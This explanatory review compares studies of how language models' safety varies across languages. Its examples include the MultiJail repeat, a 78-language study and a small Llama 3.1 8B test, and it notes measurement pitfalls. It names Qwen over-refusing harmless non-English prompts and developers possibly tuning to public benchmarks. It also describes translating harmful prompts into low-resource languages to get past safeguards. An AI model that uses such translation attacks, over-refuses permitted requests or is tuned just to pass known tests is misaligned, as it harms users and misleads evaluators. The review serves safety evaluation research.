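In an appendix to ROK-FORTRESS, Lee and colleagues repeated the MultiJail test with 13 newer models. They collected 81,900 answers, two per model for every prompt in each of the ten languages. The average unsafe rate was 24.5% in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in four high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), a gap of 2.3 points. In 2023, Deng and colleagues found GPT-4 about 9 points less safe in the same three low-resource languages than in English.

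The table gives each model's gap in percentage points. A positive number means that the model was less safe in the low-resource languages.

| Gap | Models |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Llama 3.1 8B (+17.4), EXAONE 3.5 7.8B (+9.4), Mistral Large 3 (+8.8), Gemini 3 Pro (+2.8) |
| 0 to 1 | Gemma 2 9B (+0.7), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (+0.04) |
| Below 0 | DeepSeek V3.2 (−0.1), GPT-5.2 (−0.2), Claude Opus 4.5 (−0.3), o4-mini (−0.5), Llama 4 (−1.1), Kimi K2 (−1.5), Qwen 3 (−1.5) |

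The average gap comes entirely from Mistral Large 3, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The other ten models have an average gap of −0.2 points. The appendix says all 13 models were released in 2025 and 2026, but EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 are small models from 2024. Mistral Large 3 is therefore the only large, recent model in the test with a wide gap.

Some of the appendix's summary statements don't match its numbers. It puts the gap for every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within 1 point of zero, but Gemini 3 Pro's gap is 2.8 points. It also gives a p-value of 0.24 for the average gap of 2.3 points, which would mean that chance often produces a gap this large. If the 81,900 answers were counted separately, 2.3 points would be more than six standard errors, so the test must have counted the data in some other way.

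Although the gap was small, the models still gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of the prompts on average, even in high-resource languages. That rate is surprisingly high for direct requests. GPT-4's unsafe rate in English was below 1% in 2023, so the repeat probably used a stricter definition of "unsafe". The appendix doesn't name the judge or explain how it treated nonsense. If the judge counted any helpful answer as unsafe, helpful answers to harmless-looking MultiJail prompts would have raised the rate in every language.

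### Failures in 78 low-resource languages

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among prompts answered safely in English, the mean share that got an unsafe answer in another language ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The failures were concentrated in certain language families, mostly the same ones for every model.

Migone warns that the ranking of language families is confounded with degenerate translations, which have broken down into repeated or meaningless text. A family may therefore look unsafe because models fail in its languages or because the translation system does. The worst families also differed between models, and these differences remained after every control Migone applied. That makes sense if all the models received the same translations, because a bad translation would tend to affect them all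 similarly and so probably wouldn't cause the differences.

Comparisons between models also call for caution, because rankings can depend on how the rate is calculated. Migone calculated the conditional rate from the same answers in three ways that are meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose model A answers 900 of 1,000 prompts safely in English but fails on 270 of those in Hausa, a conditional failure rate of 30%. Model B answers only the 600 easiest prompts safely in English and fails on 150 of those in Hausa, a rate of 25%, so B looks safer. But on the 600 prompts that both models answered safely in English, A might fail on only 120 in Hausa, or 20%. A's overall rate is higher because it also includes the 300 harder prompts that only A answered safely in English, and A failed on 150 of those in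 Hausa.

The models may also be older than the paper's date suggests. In November 2025, Welo Data (2025) announced results from what appears to be the same study. Both covered ten models and 79 languages, and Welo Data reported 210,000 answers, or about 266 prompts per language for each model. If the data is the same, the October 2026 paper describes models from November 2025 or earlier. Welo Data sells multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that safety training in English isn't enough. Its *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes a method that used commercial machine translation, with human checks of samples, and an automated grader.

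### No failures in English, 35 in other languages

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, from September 2026, reports a much smaller test. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts from HarmBench, but it gave unsafe answers to 35 (9.3%) of the 375 translations of those prompts into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The rate ranged from 6.7% to 10.7% across the five languages.

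Of the 35 failures, 24 came from the 25 "contextual" prompts, which add background text to the request and make up only a third of all prompts. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0013 for the difference between English and the other languages combined, but that calculation treats the 375 translations as independent even though they contain only 75 different requests. Some individual failures are also uncertain. For instance, the 24% failure rate for contextual prompts in Yoruba is based on six answers that a small classifier labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked.

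The paper contrasts its 9.3% with the 79% that Yong and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023, and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training may explain the drop. However, the 79% is the share of prompts that failed in at least one of four languages. The equivalent figure for the new test, across its five languages, would be between 13% and 47%, depending on how often the same prompts failed in several languages. The tests also used different models and prompts, so the two results don't show a trend.

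### How much each difference between the studies could explain

The next table compares the three studies. For the 79-language study, the entries for prompts, translation and judge come from Welo Data's accounts.

| | MultiJail repeat | 79-language study | September 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages besides English | 9, of which 3 are low-resource | 78, all low-resource | 5 |
| Prompts per language | 315 | About 266 | 75 |
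| Translation | Native speakers | Machine, with human checks of samples | Machine |
| Judge | Not stated | Automated grader | Llama Guard 3 1B |
| Measure | Unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus rate in high-resource ones | Unsafe rate among prompts answered safely in English | Unsafe rate in each language |
| Models | 13, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 widely deployed models | Llama 3.1 8B |
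| Result | Gap of 2.3 points on average (−1.5 to +17.4) | 21.9% to 44.4% | 9.3%, against 0% in English |

The size of the safety gap between languages depends heavily on which model is tested. In the MultiJail repeat, where every model answered the same prompts, the gaps differ by up to 19 points. The September test used only Llama 3.1 8B, which had the widest gap in the repeat. The two studies agree about that model, so the choice of models is enough to explain why their overall results differ.

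*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation (2026)* also found a safety gap between languages, using different prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful XSTest prompts significantly less often in 9 of the 11 other languages than in English. It refused 97.5% of them in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful prompts about equally often in all the languages, but it refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A study that measured only unsafe answers would have found no gap for Qwen and missed these extra refusals.

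The use of a conditional rate could explain much of the lower end of Migone's range, because this measure also counts random failures as if the language caused them. In the MultiJail repeat, the average unsafe rate in low-resource languages was 24.5%, but the gap was only 2.3 points. If failures in those languages had been unrelated to failures in English, the conditional rate would also have been about 24.5%, which is above the bottom of Migone's range. In practice, the same requests tend to fail in several languages, so the conditional rate would have been lower.

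The overall rate of unsafe answers in English would show how much of this is a real gap. Suppose a model answers 180 of 1,000 prompts unsafely in English and has a conditional rate of 21.9%, meaning that it answers about 180 of the other 820 unsafely in the second language. If it answers the original 180 safely in that language, its unsafe rate is 18% in both. When the English rate is below 18%, a conditional rate of 21.9% always means that the model is less safe in the other language. For a conditional rate of 44.4%, the threshold is 31%, so the measure alone is unlikely to explain the top of the range.

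The choice of languages could account for a difference of 20 percentage points or more in some models and almost none in others. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, attacks on Olmo-3.1-32B succeeded 1.1% of the time in Chinese, 15.5% in Bengali, 24.4% in Albanian and 26.8% in Belarusian, while attacks on Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 0% of the time in all four. Migone's 78 languages probably include many that are harder for models than Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, each of which has tens of millions of speakers.

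The effect of translation errors is harder to estimate, and it could go in either direction. In the September test, keeping only the prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed changed the unsafe rates by at most 2.4 points. But the effect could be much larger in languages that translation systems handle badly, and Migone's warning about degenerate translations suggests that the 79-language study includes some of these languages.

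The measured rate of harmful answers can shift by about 10 points when a judge reads the language poorly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* had a judge label 163 answers to Igbo requests, first as written and then in translation. The judge labeled 46.6% of the originals and 57.1% of the translations as harmful. Either figure could be closer to the truth, because translation can add errors as well as make an answer easier to judge.

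Missing verdicts can also distort a result. In an early experiment for *AfriGuard (2026)*, a study of safety in African languages, up to 70% of judgements failed or were blocked for unsafe prompts in these languages, because the judge models' safety training interfered. If researchers drop those cases, the remaining answers may be the less dangerous ones, which would make the model look safer than it is.

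Differences between models and between measures are therefore large enough to explain most of the apparent conflict. Harder languages, bad translations and judging errors probably also contribute to the upper part of Migone's range, but how much each contributes is unknown. Scoring the 79-language answers with the plain unsafe rate would help narrow this down without requiring any new answers.

### The gap changes with the task

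The same model can be less safe outside English on one test and safer on another. Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe in three low-resource languages on MultiJail's short requests. On the elaborate prompts in the main part of ROK-FORTRESS, its risk score was 28 points lower in Korean than in English, the largest drop of any model. Korean isn't one of those three languages, so the results don't contradict each other, but a single number can't describe the model's safety outside English.

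*Lumen-bench (2026)* extends the comparison to 30 models that can use tools, testing each on identical scenarios in English and four other languages. With one set of background instructions, 14 of the models behaved unsafely more often in Hindi than in English, 4 did so less often and 12 were tied. In Portuguese, 14 were less safe than in English and 5 were safer. Most of the tied models showed no unsafe behaviour in either language. According to the paper, the evidence for a gap varies with the language, the instructions and the method of analysis.

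The Portuguese result is unusual because the scenarios were originally in Portuguese, so bad translation into Portuguese can't explain it. Translation into English might still have made the English scenarios less effective. Similarly, MultiJail's prompts were originally in English, and translation might have made them less effective in other languages. That could explain why 22 of 61 model configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages on that test. A study could check this by writing half of its prompts in each language and translating each half into the other language.

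### What developers report

In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that safety training can become less effective when users write in languages other than English, particularly in low-resource languages or a mixture of languages. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The brief also mentions a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested models' safeguards against five categories of harm.

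A model can have a low overall rate of unsafe answers and still be much less safe in some languages. If English supplied 95% of the prompts in a test, a model with an unsafe rate of 1% in English and 20% elsewhere would have an overall rate of about 2%. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless answers to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That could be true whether the model is equally safe in every language or has a serious weakness in a few.

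Results by language would be most useful alongside a list of the languages used in safety training. While the training data is secret, outsiders can't distinguish transfer from direct training. The results also need regular updates. The Claude models in the MultiJail repeat were Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 by September 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026).

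### Why success on MultiJail says little about untested languages

Because MultiJail has been public since 2023, developers may have trained on its languages or prompts. Such training would close the gap on MultiJail but might not make a model safer in Twi or Quechua.

The closed gap is weak evidence that safety carries over to other languages, because it would be likely either way. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of a closed gap is 90% if a model's safety extends to most languages, and 70% if its developer has fixed only the languages in well-known tests. Someone who began with even odds between these explanations should then give the first a probability of 56%. Now suppose the model does equally well on a new test in Twi, and that the chance of this is 90% under the first explanation and 20% under the second. Starting from even odds, that result alone would raise the probability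 of the first explanation to 82%. A new test is more informative when the developer is less likely to have prepared for it.

A gap that persists on an old benchmark is more informative than one that has closed. Mistral Large 3's 8.8-point gap can't be due to preparation for the test, and a developer that hasn't closed the gap in well-known test languages probably hasn't closed it in obscure ones.

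Tests outside MultiJail's ten languages have given mixed results. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, GPT-4o mini had the widest gap, 23 points between English and Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most consistent model across English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the models understood Yoruba poorly, which kept their attack success rates down without making them safe. Aya 101 was trained on African languages but still had one of the lowest comprehension rates in Yoruba, at 28%. These models are now old, and later versions could have higher attack success rates as they understand more of what users ask.

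Even a benchmark that covers many languages can't reveal kinds of harm that its authors left out. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* compares this problem to that of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen and which manufacturers calibrated mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More tests on people with light skin would not have revealed the error. Similarly, translating a list of American harms into 78 languages can't show how a model handles a request that is dangerous only because of a local conflict or custom.

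Developers can correct some of these omissions by learning from incidents after release, but the paper argues that this process is also biased, because AI incident databases rely mostly on English-language news and are less likely to record harms in small language communities. Existing benchmarks do little to detect the harms that these databases miss. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of them specifically about safety, and found that they were designed largely for English and other high-resource languages.

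Running a test in a new language now takes little time or computing power. The September 2026 experiment took about two hours on a consumer laptop, including translation and scoring. It did not have Yoruba speakers write prompts about local harms or check the answers, which would have taken longer.
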